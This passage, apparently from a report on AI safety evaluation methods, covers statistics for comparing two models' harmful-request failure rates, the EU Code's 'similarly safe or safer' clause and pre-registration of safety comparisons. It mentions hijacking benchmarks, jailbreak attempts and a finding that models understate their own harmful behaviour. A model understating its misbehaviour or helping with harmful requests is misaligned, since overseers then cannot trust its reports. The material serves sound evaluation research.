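Suppose A and B each receive the same 1,000 requests. Both fail on 15, A alone fails on 5 and B alone on 45, so the totals are still 20 and 60. McNemar's test ignores the 950 requests on which the models agree and asks whether a fair coin could plausibly have split the other 50 as unevenly as 45 to 5. With b and c for the numbers on which only A and only B fail, the standard error of the difference is

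√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives 0.70 points, compared with 0.87 for separate samples. With this much overlap, testers would need about 240 requests to distinguish 2% from 6%, instead of the 370 needed with separate samples.

Pairing helps more when the two models tend to fail on the same items. The original A fails at random on 2% of attempts at any request, so its failures are unrelated to B's and pairing doesn't help. Failures usually overlap much more between two versions of the same model, so pairing helps most there. Testers have to keep the result for each item to do this analysis, because the two totals don't show how often both models failed on the same one.

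### Related requests and repeated answers

All these sample sizes assume that the requests are independent. If testers take 100 harmful requests and write each in ten ways, they have 1,000 prompts but much less than 1,000 prompts' worth of evidence. When items come in groups of k and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)ρ

With k = 10 and ρ = 0.5, this factor is 5.5, so the 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 180 independent ones. *AgentDojo*, the hijacking benchmark described earlier, builds its 629 cases from only 27 attacker goals. If the outcome depends mostly on the goal, an interval that treats the 629 cases as independent will be far too narrow. The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which sums each group's deviations from the overall average before squaring the total, so that related errors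 aren't treated as independent.

Repeated answers to one request form a group too. Suppose testers send each of 100 requests to both models ten times, and A fails on 2% of its answers and B on 6%. A's failures fall at random across all its answers, so ten answers to one request are as informative as answers to ten different requests. B gives the same answer to a request every time, so its 1,000 answers are only as informative as 100. Treating all the answers as independent gives a 95% interval of -5.7 to -2.3 points for the difference between A and B. The correct interval is about -8.7 to 0.7 points, so the difference is not statistically significant.

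But the interval is correct only for a claim about harmful requests in general. In February 2026, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduced a report that separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models, such as A and B, can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. On those 100 requests alone, the interval is about -4.9 to -3.1, because B's rate is known exactly and only A's varies. A developer could say with confidence that A fails less often on this benchmark, but couldn't yet say the same about similar requests.

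The two measures need different calculations. NIST points out that the common method, dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy. More trials per question can make either estimate more precise, but for generalized accuracy they can't make up for having too few questions, as B's case shows.

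NIST also proposes generalized linear mixed models, a kind of regression that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question. These regressions rely on more assumptions than simple averages, but often give narrower intervals. They also divide the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. The 22 language models NIST studied averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, but on one task their answers to each question were more consistent and their scores differed more from question to question. B's failures come entirely from differences between questions, and A's entirely from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's three example benchmarks all test capabilities, but a safety tester could divide the variation in the same way to decide whether to pay for more requests or for more answers to each request.

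Another NIST document, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers the wider process of choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST published this guidance as a draft in January 2026 and asked for comments by the end of March.

### False winners among many measures

Each extra measure makes it more likely that at least one will show a significant difference by chance. If two equally safe models are compared on 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. These errors favour each model equally often, so each developer has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" lead to advertise.

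The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each result has to be significant at the 0.25% level, and separating 2% from 6% takes about 710 requests instead of 370. Holm's method gives the same protection with somewhat more power. Testers compare the smallest of k p-values with 5%/k, the next smallest with 5%/(k − 1) and so on, and stop at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

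B's main advantage is that it has fewer severe failures. If A has 10 in 1,000 requests and B has 2, the p-value is about 0.04, which is significant if this is the only comparison. But if the testers compared the models on four measures, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0125, and the difference would not be significant. The p-value for total failures, where A has 20 and B has 60, would still be well below that threshold.

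A claim that has to hold on every measure needs no correction for multiple testing. If a developer must show that its model is non-inferior on all ten measures, a lucky result on one of them isn't enough. But requiring every test to succeed reduces power. If each test has an 80% chance of succeeding and the tests are independent, all ten succeed only 11% of the time. A developer can establish dominance statistically by showing non-inferiority on every measure and superiority on at least one, correcting only the superiority tests.

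Comparing many models causes the same problem as comparing many measures. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so if all twelve were equally safe, about three pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. The model that scores best will also look safer than it is. If 20 models all fail 2% of the time and each is tested on 1,000 requests, the lowest measured failure rate will typically be about 1.2%. Testing the best-scoring model again on new requests gives a fairer estimate of its failure rate.

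### An audit of claims that two models match

Developers often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and then make an equivalence claim, that it performs practically as well as the original. Singh audited 17 such claims in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (August 2026). Seven came from papers on compression methods, seven from official model cards or blogs, and three from software vendors' documentation. Singh excluded one because the sentence recorded as the claim didn't appear in its source.

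None of the other 16 sources stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number, but only as a measured result. None released item-by-item results for the tasks its claim was about, although three released them for other tasks. Outsiders therefore can't run a paired test on any of these claims, and Singh didn't. The audit checks only whether each evaluation was large enough for such a test to be informative.

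Five sources reported too little even for that or used a measure that didn't fit the method. With a margin of two points, 10 of the remaining 11 evaluations had enough items. The exception, from the paper that introduced the popular compression method GPTQ, had 1,838 items and needed 2,010. This result depends on an assumed rate of disagreement between the two models, since no source reported one. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false.

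The toolkit that accompanies the audit calculates how many items a paired equivalence test needs:

n = p_d × ((1.645 + 0.842) / m)²

where p_d is the share of items that only one of the two models gets right. What matters is how often the models disagree, and not how hard the questions are. For a two-point margin, the typical requirement is 2,164 items on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 749 on the harder GPQA, because compressed models change fewer of their answers there. Halving the margin quadruples both numbers.

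The formula appears to contain an error. Singh gives its power as 80% when the models' true accuracy is equal, but an equivalence result has to clear both limits, and at this sample size it has a 20% chance of failing at each. The power is therefore 60%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 raises the power to 80% and increases every required sample size by about 39%, so the typical figure across all benchmarks rises from 1,855 items to about 2,570. The printed numbers are right for a non-inferiority claim, where only one limit counts. With the corrected formula, the GPTQ paper would fall further short, and some of the ten evaluations that passed might fail.

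Singh took the disagreement rates from 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The typical share of items that changed between right and wrong was about five times the typical change in accuracy, because gains and losses mostly cancelled. In 145 comparisons, accuracy was identical before and after compression, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right. In 1,207 of the 1,707 comparisons, about 71%, the data could show neither a difference nor equivalence within two points.

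This cancellation could be a serious problem for safety claims. A new version of B might still comply with 6% of harmful requests, but if the old version refused half of those, the new one might have stopped giving careless medical advice and started helping with malware. Singh's recommendation to report the share of changed items beside the net difference is therefore probably even more useful for safety than for accuracy. Singh also recommends stating a margin, running the paired test, comparing the sample size with the required size and releasing the results for each item. The published tables cover only capability benchmarks, so safety testers would have to measure their own disagreement rate first.

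### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU code

The European Union's rules for developers of the most advanced models include a comparative safety claim. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter defines a "similarly safe or safer model", and a developer whose model has that status is excused from several duties. Besides the exemption from outside evaluation before release mentioned earlier, the developer needn't give independent evaluators free access to the model after release. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes another exemption. The developer needn't reassess its most capable model every six months if that model has the status for every identified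 risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer also needn't publish summaries of its safety documents.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the English text of the definition. A developer compares its model with a "safe reference model" on one systemic risk at a time, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, and three conditions apply:

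- The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any "materially different systemic risk scenario" for the new model.
- On benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, none of its scores is higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".
- No known differences between the models could foreseeably cause "a material increase in the systemic risk", and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

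Despite its name, the status is a non-inferiority claim, so it doesn't require anyone to show that a model is safer. Its definition names the risk, requires a specific reference model and, for comparisons, specifies that "model" means a single version. Advertisements usually leave these things vague.

But the Code gives no number for the margin, and its wording allows two readings. If "margin of error" means the statistical uncertainty of the test, then any difference too small to be significant counts as equal. Suppose the reference model answers 40 of 100 dangerous questions correctly and the new model answers 50. The 95% interval for the increase runs from about -4 to 24 points, which includes zero, so the new model would pass. A smaller test would make passing easier still. On the second reading, the developer must show that any increase is negligible, which a test of 100 questions couldn't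 do. This reading fits the rest of the text better, because the Code calls for "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error, which makes sense only if uncertainty counts against the developer.

Some tolerance is necessary because the new model must score no higher than the reference model on every benchmark. If the two models are equally capable, and the new one is equally likely to score higher or lower on each of ten independent benchmarks, it has about a 0.1% chance of scoring higher on none of them. The Code also lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk, which leaves them room for judgment after they have seen the scores.

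The Code also doesn't name any benchmarks, though they must be both "state-of-the-art" and "light-weight". It calls for scientific rigour, but mentions sample size, significance and statistical power only as examples of how a developer might show it. The benchmarks also measure only what a model can do. If A and B were equally capable, B would satisfy the second condition with A as its reference, even though it complies with three times as many harmful requests in one try. Only the third condition covers refusals and other safeguards, and it mostly concerns *known* differences. A developer that had measured the 2% and 6% would have to consider them, while one that had never compared the models' refusals would have no known difference to consider, although regulators could reply that it had reasonable grounds to look.

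A model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference model without having had the full risk assessment. A newer model must have gone through the assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. In either case, the developer must know enough about the model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Under the Code, developers are presumed to know enough about their own models. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the duties it had skipped.

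It isn't clear whether a model that qualified as "similarly safe or safer" can become the reference for the next one. The Code refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment for such models, so one could argue that they haven't completed it and can't be references. If regulators accept them, the baseline could drift as described earlier, unless every model in the series must also stay within the margin of the original reference.

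## What pre-registration does and how well it has worked

Other safety comparisons, like those under the EU code, leave room for judgment after the scores are in. Anyone comparing two models makes many choices, and can conclude that either one is safer without reporting a false number. Allowing ten tries per request instead of one can change which model looks safer, and so can counting a severe failure as ten mild ones instead of five. Readers who see only the final choice can't tell whether another reasonable choice would have reversed the result.

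Pre-registration takes away this freedom. The evaluator records the hypothesis, measures and decision rule before anyone knows the results, in a place where nobody can change them afterwards.

### How choices produce a winner

Even if two models are equally safe, an evaluator who runs many tests can pick out differences that arose by chance. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. Four judge prompts and five measures are enough to make 20 tests. If those tests reuse the same responses, they aren't independent, so the chance is lower than 64% but still well above 5%. Choosing when to stop has a similar effect. An evaluator who checks the results after every 200 requests, stops at the first significant difference and gives up at 1,000 will find one about 14% of the time, even when the models are equally safe.

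Corrections for multiple tests, such as Bonferroni's, only help readers who know how many tests the evaluator ran. They also don't help with A and B, because the differences between them are real and point in opposite directions. Even an honest evaluator can bias the comparison. Someone who expects A to be safer will probably look for a bug when B comes out ahead, but see no reason to look when A does.

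*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much such choices can change a result. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number just mentioned. The experiment was run in 2,430 versions, which varied the model family, system prompt, questions, treatment of outliers and a few other details. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have picked three models that all showed the effect and presented them as evidence that it was robust.

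Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI agents are unusually exposed to this problem because they are flexible and cheap. Psychologists who study people also have many choices, but each new version of an experiment takes weeks and costs money. A new version of an agent experiment takes seconds and costs pennies, and the abandoned versions do not appear in the paper. Vaccaro therefore proposes a template in which researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried before registering. They also report the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the retry limit and the rule for handling refusals, which could decide the result of a safety test.

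### What else gets called a commitment

*Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) describes how researchers can pre-register by filing a plan with a registry or by submitting a registered report to a journal. A registered report adds two protections that a registry doesn't offer. Reviewers criticise the plan before the study begins, while the researchers can still change it, and the journal agrees to publish the results even if they are disappointing.

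A published protocol describes how researchers intend to run a study. It can serve as a registration if it appears before the results, has a fixed date and covers the analysis. A protocol that specifies the prompts but not how the testers will decide which model is safer omits the most important choice.

A company's capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the company has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. The threshold applies to one model at a time and doesn't provide a way to compare two. The company may also still be free to choose the tests or revise the threshold.

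A benchmark such as AILuminate fixes the prompts, judges and grade boundaries for everyone. But a developer can still run six benchmarks and report only the two that its model won. Vaccaro considers conventional benchmarks fairly safe from this kind of search for a favorable result because their test sets and metrics are standard. That seems too optimistic for safety benchmarks, given how much Zhang changed DeepSeek V3's failure rate on HarmBench just by changing the judge's instructions.

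### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the best-known evidence from medicine. It covers 55 large randomised trials of drugs or supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. None of the earlier trials had registered before publication, while all of the later ones had done so on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov.

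The drop fits the idea that earlier researchers had measured many outcomes and made whichever looked best their main one. Seven of the 30 earlier papers didn't specify a main outcome. Stronger evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to make that measure their main outcome, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate.

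But the comparison can't show that registration caused the drop, and Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that it did. The registered trials in their sample are exactly the later ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add. The institute had also become more involved in running the trials, and journals had adopted stricter reporting standards. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a few explanations. For example, researchers compared the treatment with a placebo about as often in both periods (60% and 64%), so tougher comparison treatments don't explain the drop.

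Another reason for caution is that, according to their tables, 18 of the 25 later trials had received funding before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Many must therefore have registered after work had begun, and registering before publication is a much weaker condition than registering before the data came in. Either late registration still restrained the researchers, or something else accounts for part of the change.

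### Registered studies in psychology

In psychology, researchers can compare registered and unregistered studies from the same years, so changes over time can't explain a difference between the two groups. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported it in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

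The 96% is suspiciously high even without the comparison. If every hypothesis in those papers had been true, and every study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, only about 80% of the results should have been positive. Some negative results must have gone unpublished, or some positive ones came from flexible analysis, or both.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because researchers chose which format to use. Those who doubt a hypothesis, or want to check someone else's, may be more likely to submit a registered report. Scheel and colleagues say only that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both are a plausible factor. A registered report also combines a fixed plan with guaranteed publication, so this study can't separate their effects. *Preregistration in practice*, a later comparison of psychology studies, summarises two others that counted ordinary registrations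 together with registered reports:

| Comparison | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues (registered reports only) | 44% | 96% | 52 |
| Toth and colleagues | 48% | 66% | 18 |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | 64% | 79% | 15 |

The samples and methods differ, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that guaranteed publication may matter at least as much as the pre-registered plan. If so, ordinary registration would not be enough for safety claims, because a developer could register ten comparisons with a rival and publish only the three it won.

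A plan also does little if researchers quietly depart from it. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, looked at every article that carried a "Preregistered" badge in the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. The articles had 38 plans. The researchers had to set aside 11, four because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan and seven because the plan lacked basic details. (Six of those seven didn't specify a statistical analysis.)

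They compared the other 27 plans with the published studies. Two studies followed their plans completely, and one disclosed all its departures. The other 24 each had at least one departure that wasn't fully disclosed, most often in the analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding participants (12), where researchers have the most room to change the result.

Claesen and colleagues counted departures of any size and didn't test whether they affected the conclusions, so these figures don't show that 24 studies were wrong. One disclosed departure was a sample of 81 children instead of the planned 80. The audit also covers only a small number of studies, all from the first years of the practice at one journal, which didn't review the plans. It does show that a badge alone is poor evidence that researchers followed a plan. Registration is useful even when researchers ignore it, because nobody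 could have found these departures without the plans.

### Registering before the model exists

A registration date is weaker evidence of advance planning for a language model test than for a heart trial. A heart trial takes years, so a plan filed before the first patient enrols must be older than the results. But an evaluator can run a public model on 1,000 prompts in an afternoon, see which setup gives the best answer, and then register that setup as if it had been chosen in advance.

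*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to limit p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until something is significant. The researcher registers the whole procedure and a rule for which future models are eligible, then runs the procedure on the first eligible model released afterwards. Outsiders can't have tuned the procedure to a model they haven't been able to use.

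They tried this on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, a model classified 100 scientific peer reviews as written by a person or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the researchers assumed that AI had written none of them. In the other, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. No diet or other intervention came between the two days, so the second day should have been lower about half the time. The researchers ran each task in 11 setups with different prompts and settings. They counted a setup as a successful "hack" if the model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or the second day as lower in at least 53% of pairs.

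They ran 14 existing models, registered the protocol on 25 March 2026, and then ran six models released later. Across all 20 models, a setup that worked as a hack on one model failed on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (72.7%). Most of these cases came from models that existed before the registration. Only the first later model, xAI's Grok 4.20, was a confirmatory test, and the other five were exploratory follow-ups. Of the seven setups that had worked on the model released just before Grok 4.20, six failed on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the 95% interval for that failure rate runs from about 49% to 97%.

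Interpreting these percentages requires a baseline, which can be calculated from the published tables. On the diary task, 44 of 184 usable results (24%) reached the threshold. Setups that had reached it on one model reached it again on the next 27% of the time, so someone trying to cheat would have gained almost nothing by picking them. On the reviews, 12% of all results reached the threshold, compared with 26% for setups that had reached it on the previous model, so some of those hacks carried over.

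The diary threshold is also very low. A fair coin comes up heads at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues say a result would need to reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two of the 184 did. They chose the lower threshold to make small shifts visible. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a setup's small accidental effects don't carry over from one model to the next, but much weaker evidence about strong manipulation.

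The protection held up reasonably well against a hypothetical, more strategic cheat. At least 60% of hacks still failed if the cheat registered the most promising setup, and at least 50% failed if all the models came from one company, although some of those groups were very small. When the researchers built a real effect into the diary data, the next model detected it about as often as a second run on the same model did. Someone who registered on a random day during the study would have waited a median of only about ten days for the next eligible model.

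A researcher could also cheat by registering many plans privately and revealing only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues reply that one registry, AsPredicted, blocks near-duplicate plans and that another, OSF, makes every plan public after a delay. Neither measure would stop someone who spread different plans across several registries.

The method has two further limits for safety comparisons. Developers can test their own models long before release, so the release date only limits when outsiders can test them. A claim about A and B, which are both already available, can't wait for a new model, so the test requests have to be new instead.

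### Thirteen predictions about nine evaluations

Researchers can get some of the same protection by holding back part of their data. Blandfort and Pawar did this in *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026) to test whether language models can predict their own behaviour. They measured 12 model configurations on nine evaluations, including tests of flattery, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. They developed their methods on one part of the data, wrote down 13 expected outcomes with numerical limits, and only then scored the predictions on the rest. They also wrote in advance what they would say if each claim failed.

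Nine outcomes came out exactly as specified, one did so partially and three did not. One of the failures would have looked like a solid finding without the held-back data. It concerned a method that predicts a model's behaviour from how the model acts in invented scenarios. In the development data, the correlation between predicted and measured behaviour was 0.22 higher when the scenario writer could see the real test questions. In the held-back data, the difference was -0.01, with an interval from -0.11 to 0.09.

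Another failure was an inconclusive equivalence test. Blandfort and Pawar expected to show that larger models describe themselves no better than smaller ones, within a margin of 0.05. The observed difference was only 0.02, but its interval ran from -0.12 to 0.17, so they reported that they had found no improvement but could not rule one out.

Nine out of 13 is a respectable result, though some of the limits were easy to meet. For several claims, the test value only had to stay under a ceiling set 0.10 above the development value. The researchers also froze the document in their own code repository, so readers have to rely on the researchers' word for its dates more than they would with a registry.

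### A null result and an estimate of 1.4

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of added harm, the most expensive safety measure to test. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt, with harmless materials, five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet, and the rest could also use leading language models with their safety classifiers switched off.

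The registered main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that is far from statistically significant. Later, the researchers combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

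A developer could quote the first result as evidence that its models add no danger, and a critic could quote the second as evidence that they do. The critic could find stronger support in the paper's results for participants who attended nearly every session. Among them, 79.7% of those with language models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without, a difference that is significant at the 5% level. Because of the registration, readers know that the researchers had committed to the first comparison and that they built the combined model only after seeing how few people had finished.

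The registration is good but not perfect. Hong and colleagues filed the trial with AsPredicted before participants began. They filed the detailed analysis plan after the trial had started, but before they learned which participants had used language models. In that plan they replaced the registered statistical test with one that suits small counts. After the trial ended, they also lowered the threshold for success on one task to a fifth of its original value. They still didn't know who had been in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the threshold to favour either one. They disclose both changes in the paper, unlike most of the psychologists in Claesen's sample.

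Neither number is enough to determine whether the models were dangerous. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the much lower rates they got, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the null result doesn't show that language models add nothing. The figure of 1.4 is based on more of the data and may well be closer to the truth, but its interval includes the possibility of no effect. It would be a good hypothesis to register for another trial, preferably with newer models, since the ones tested dated from the summer of 2025.

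### Bad measures and unexpected findings

Registration can't repair a bad measure. An evaluator could register a comparison of A and B by accuracy on the BBQ bias test, follow the plan exactly, and still learn mostly which model reads more carefully. If the plan used a score that rises as safety falls, following it would lead the evaluator to name the wrong model as safer. Registration may even make the problem worse if readers take it as a sign of quality.

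Pre-registration lets critics object to a measure before anyone knows which model it favours, when their objections are easier to believe. This only works if someone reads the plan, which is a good reason to have outsiders review it first, as journals do with registered reports. The measure should still be fixed in advance even if it might turn out to be a bad one, because a bad measure chosen after the results are known has the same faults and may also have been chosen because it favours one model.

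The other objection is that fixed plans get in the way of discovery. Safety testers often find the most important failures by following a hunch, and new jailbreaks appear after a plan is written but before it is carried out. A tester who ignored a new attack because it wasn't in the plan would be doing the job badly.

Researchers who pre-register can still run any other test they like, as long as they label it exploratory. Blandfort and Pawar did this with one of their more useful findings. After scoring the held-back data, they noticed that models report less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general, and they published this with a note that the analysis wasn't pre-registered. Some discoveries don't need registration. If a tester gets a model to write working malware, that proves the model can do it, however many attempts came before. Registration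 matters more for a claim that model A writes malware less often than model B, because that claim depends on which attempts the tester counts.

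## What a pre-registered comparison of two models has to fix

A registration for a safety comparison needs eleven entries. Each one closes off a choice that could otherwise change which model looks safer.

### The claim, the systems and the requests

The registration starts with the claim and the decision it will inform. "Safer" could mean safer as a bank's email agent or as a public chatbot, and most of the later entries depend on which one is meant. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues), a protocol for planning AI evaluations, notes that many evaluators begin by choosing what to measure and never clearly state the purpose, which can bias the whole project.

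The evaluators then identify both systems by exact version, instructions, settings, filters and tools. A product name isn't enough, because many are aliases that the provider can point at a newer version at any time. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a registered study of speech transcription, locked its analysis scripts but called the models by alias and never recorded which versions had answered. Regulators face the same problem. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers use.

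The comparison also has to fix the population of requests, including the languages, the kinds of harm and how much each kind counts. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a failure rate applies only to the prompts tested or to a wider set of requests. The requests should also all test the same thing. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) compared a safety leaderboard with a ranking of the same models on newly written harmful requests and found almost no correlation between the two (Kendall's correlation of -0.016). The leaderboard averaged nine tests, of which seven measured whether a model refuses harmful requests and two measured whether its output contains harmful language. With only the seven refusal tests, the correlation rose to 0.67.

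### Attempts, harness and judge

The pre-registration should also fix the number of attempts the attacker gets, since changing that number alone can reverse whether A or B ranks as safer. It should state whether each attempt starts a new conversation and whether the attacker may use jailbreaks.

The evaluators record the harness's software version, the length limit on answers and the order in which the models receive requests. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes an automated search that seemed to have found a better way to run a small language model. Later audits found that the original setup had produced no readable answer to any of the 556 questions in a re-evaluation, and that the software had been sending the model the correct answer to each question as part of the conversation. Repeating the experiment couldn't have revealed this, because every run contained the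 same fault. A trial run on programs with known behaviour can catch some faults, including a reversed score, which the AgentDojo column in Li and Fung's study may contain.

The judge entry names the judge, its instructions and how people will check its verdicts. The check has to cover each model separately, because unequal error rates can reverse the order of two models. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) used two judge models and registered a rule that if they disagreed on more than 25% of outputs, people would settle every disagreement before the results came out. This rule would miss mistakes that both judges made. The study also found that judges that were reliable on one set of tasks weren't necessarily reliable on another, so a judge needs to be checked on the test used in the comparison.

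Evaluators may also skip a check they have registered. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful omissions in medical answers, planned to revise one judge's instructions if the judge agreed too poorly with physicians, but never ran the check. That judge had scored only 7 of the 100 responses that the physicians reviewed. A registration should therefore specify what happens to the verdict if nobody runs a planned check.

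### From the measure to the sentence

The evaluators choose one primary measure and record which direction is safer. They also set the margin, the sample size and when they will stop. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe, fixed an equivalence margin of two percentage points before any run.

A pre-registration needs a rule for refusals, errors and missing runs, because blank answers can change the result. *IatroBench* planned in its pre-registration to exclude empty outputs, but its analysis gave GPT-5.2's empty outputs a harm score of 4. Under the registered rule, five of the six models showed the predicted level of harmful omission and GPT-5.2 fell just short (p = 0.08). Either rule is defensible, since an empty answer leaves a patient without help but may only be a technical fault. The paper discloses the change in a table,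 so readers can apply the original rule themselves.

The decision rule determines the verdict from the results. It should be specific enough that two people with the same data would always reach the same verdict. The evaluators can check this by trying the rule on invented results.

The last thing to fix is the wording that each outcome permits. Before any model saw a test item, *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) set down the sentence that would report each outcome. The outcomes have to include "no verdict", because otherwise somebody will probably report an inconclusive test as evidence that the models are equally safe.

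### A registration for A and B

Suppose a company wants to run a public chat service and plans to close a user's account after one harmful request. Its evaluators could register the following plan.

| Entry | What the evaluators register |
|---|---|
| Claim and use | Whether A or B is safer against users who make one harmful request. The company will use the answer to choose a model. |
| Systems | A version 3.1 and B version 2.4, with the providers' filters on, the company's instructions, default settings and no tools. |
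| Requests | 1,000 harmful requests in English, 100 in each of ten listed categories. Writers base each one on a different documented case of misuse. |
| Attempts | One attempt per request, in a new conversation, without jailbreaks. |
| Harness | A listed version of the test software, with a limit of 2,000 tokens per answer. It sends each request to both models within a minute, in random order. In a trial run, it must score a program that always refuses at 0% and one that always gives harmful answers at 100%. |
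| Judge | A listed judge model flags possible failures. Two people who can't see which model wrote a response read every flagged response and 300 random unflagged ones per model, and a third settles disagreements. Their verdicts replace the judge's. If they find a failure the judge missed, they read all 2,000 responses. Without this check, there is no verdict. |
| Primary measure | The share of requests on which the model gives usable help towards the harm. Lower is safer. The evaluators also report severe failures and refusals of 1,000 harmless requests. |
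| Margin and sample size | One percentage point, with 1,000 requests per model. Nobody looks at the totals before the end. |
| Refusals, errors and missing runs | Refusals, empty answers and gibberish count as harmless, and the evaluators report each separately. They retry technical errors twice. They then count any remaining gaps as failures by A only, and again as failures by B only. A verdict has to hold both times. |
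| Decision rule | The evaluators calculate a 95% interval for A's failure rate minus B's. If it lies wholly below -1 point, A is safer. If it lies wholly above +1, B is safer. If it lies wholly between -1 and +1, the models are equivalent. Otherwise there is no verdict. |
| Permitted wording | "A 3.1 helped with fewer single harmful requests than B 2.4 in this test", or the reverse; "A 3.1 and B 2.4 differed by less than one point in this test"; or "No verdict: the test could not separate the models or show that they are equivalent". The next sentence gives the number of severe failures. |
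| Changes and expiry | The evaluators may amend the plan until they send the first test request. After that, any departure that could change a response, a label or a count makes the result exploratory. The verdict lapses after six months, or sooner if either provider changes its version. |

If the true failure rates are 2% for A and 6% for B, this test has about a 93% chance of finding A safer. If A fails 20 times and B fails 60 times, the interval runs from -5.7 to -2.3 points, so the evaluators can report that A helped with fewer single harmful requests. They must also report that 10 of A's failures were severe, compared with 2 of B's.

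### An equally honest registration that B wins

A second company plans an app that lets anonymous visitors ask as often as they like. It copies the registration but changes the intended use and allows ten attempts per request, and it counts a request as a failure if any attempt succeeds. Model A now fails on about 18% of requests and model B still fails on 6%. The interval for the difference runs from about 9.5 to 15.1 points, so B is safer.

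Neither company has done anything wrong. The two verdicts are compatible as long as each keeps its permitted wording, because one concerns single attempts and the other concerns ten. Shortening them to "A is safer" and "B is safer" would make them conflict.

A third company might care only about severe failures and set a margin of 0.2 points. With 1,000 requests, the interval for the difference would run from 0.1 to 1.5 points. Part of that interval is below the margin, so the result would be inconclusive even though A had five times as many severe failures as B. The company would need about 2,600 requests per model for an 80% chance of finding B safer.

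Stating the intended use lets critics challenge the other entries. If the second company had registered only one attempt per request, a critic could have pointed out before the test that its visitors can keep trying. But registration can't determine which use matters most, so a developer advertising its model can still choose a use that favors it.

### What existing instruments cover

Evaluators can start from protocols, checklists and disclosure rules that several groups have published. None of the four below covers everything a comparison of A and B needs, partly because most serve other purposes.

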